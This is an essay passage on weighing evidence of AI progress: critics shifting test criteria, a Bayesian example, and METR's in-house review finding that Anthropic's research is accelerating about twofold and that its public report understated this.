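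AI researchers have long complained that whenever a machine passes a test, critics decide the test never mattered. The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so critics were right to drop chess as a test.

A critic who counts a low score as evidence against a system has to count a high score as evidence for it. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that language models are on a path to AGI. She thinks that models on such a path would have a 90% chance of passing a certain test within two years, and other models a 30% chance. Her estimate should rise to 25% if the models pass and fall to about 1.6% if they fail. After a pass, she can still think that AGI along this path is unlikely, but not that the result was irrelevant. Sceptics who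 cited the low ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2025 should give the later scores the same attention.

A new test is fair if the critic can explain what the old one missed and proposes the new one before anyone has passed it. Marcus's 2022 list meets this standard because it is dated and he can't add to its five items later. ARC Prize's new versions mostly meet it too.

Optimists also change their criteria for AGI, usually making them easier to meet. In early 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. According to Buntz, he meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he again said that AGI had arrived, this time because of GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that he gave no definition or test.

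### Evidence that outsiders can't see

AI companies now hold some of the most important evidence about AI progress. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have been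 better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The internal results from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

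Readers have to take most of the rest on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

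METR's conclusion deserves some weight. METR takes no payment from the companies, apart from free use of their models, and has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but judged that the company's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff also hadn't expected much acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

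METR's access also revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it knew. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

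The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters if a company's safety rules depend on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR's review, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's claim that the models had not crossed it.

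However, members of METR's team disagreed with each other on some points, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration applies to well-specified tasks. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon. The assessment is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster than before, weaker evidence of how much faster, and only indirect evidence about general intelligence.

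Readers have even less evidence to assess when a company explains its own progress without publishing the details. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. Based on interviews with the people involved, the company attributed the jump to human research rather than help from AI. It admitted that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", though it said it had given external reviewers more than it published.

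A small team with a secret method has the same problem, since larger rivals could copy a published method. It could likewise let an evaluator test the system in confidence, then publish the score and the test conditions. ARC Prize's two official runs of HRM cost about $350 in computing, which almost any team hoping to raise millions could afford.
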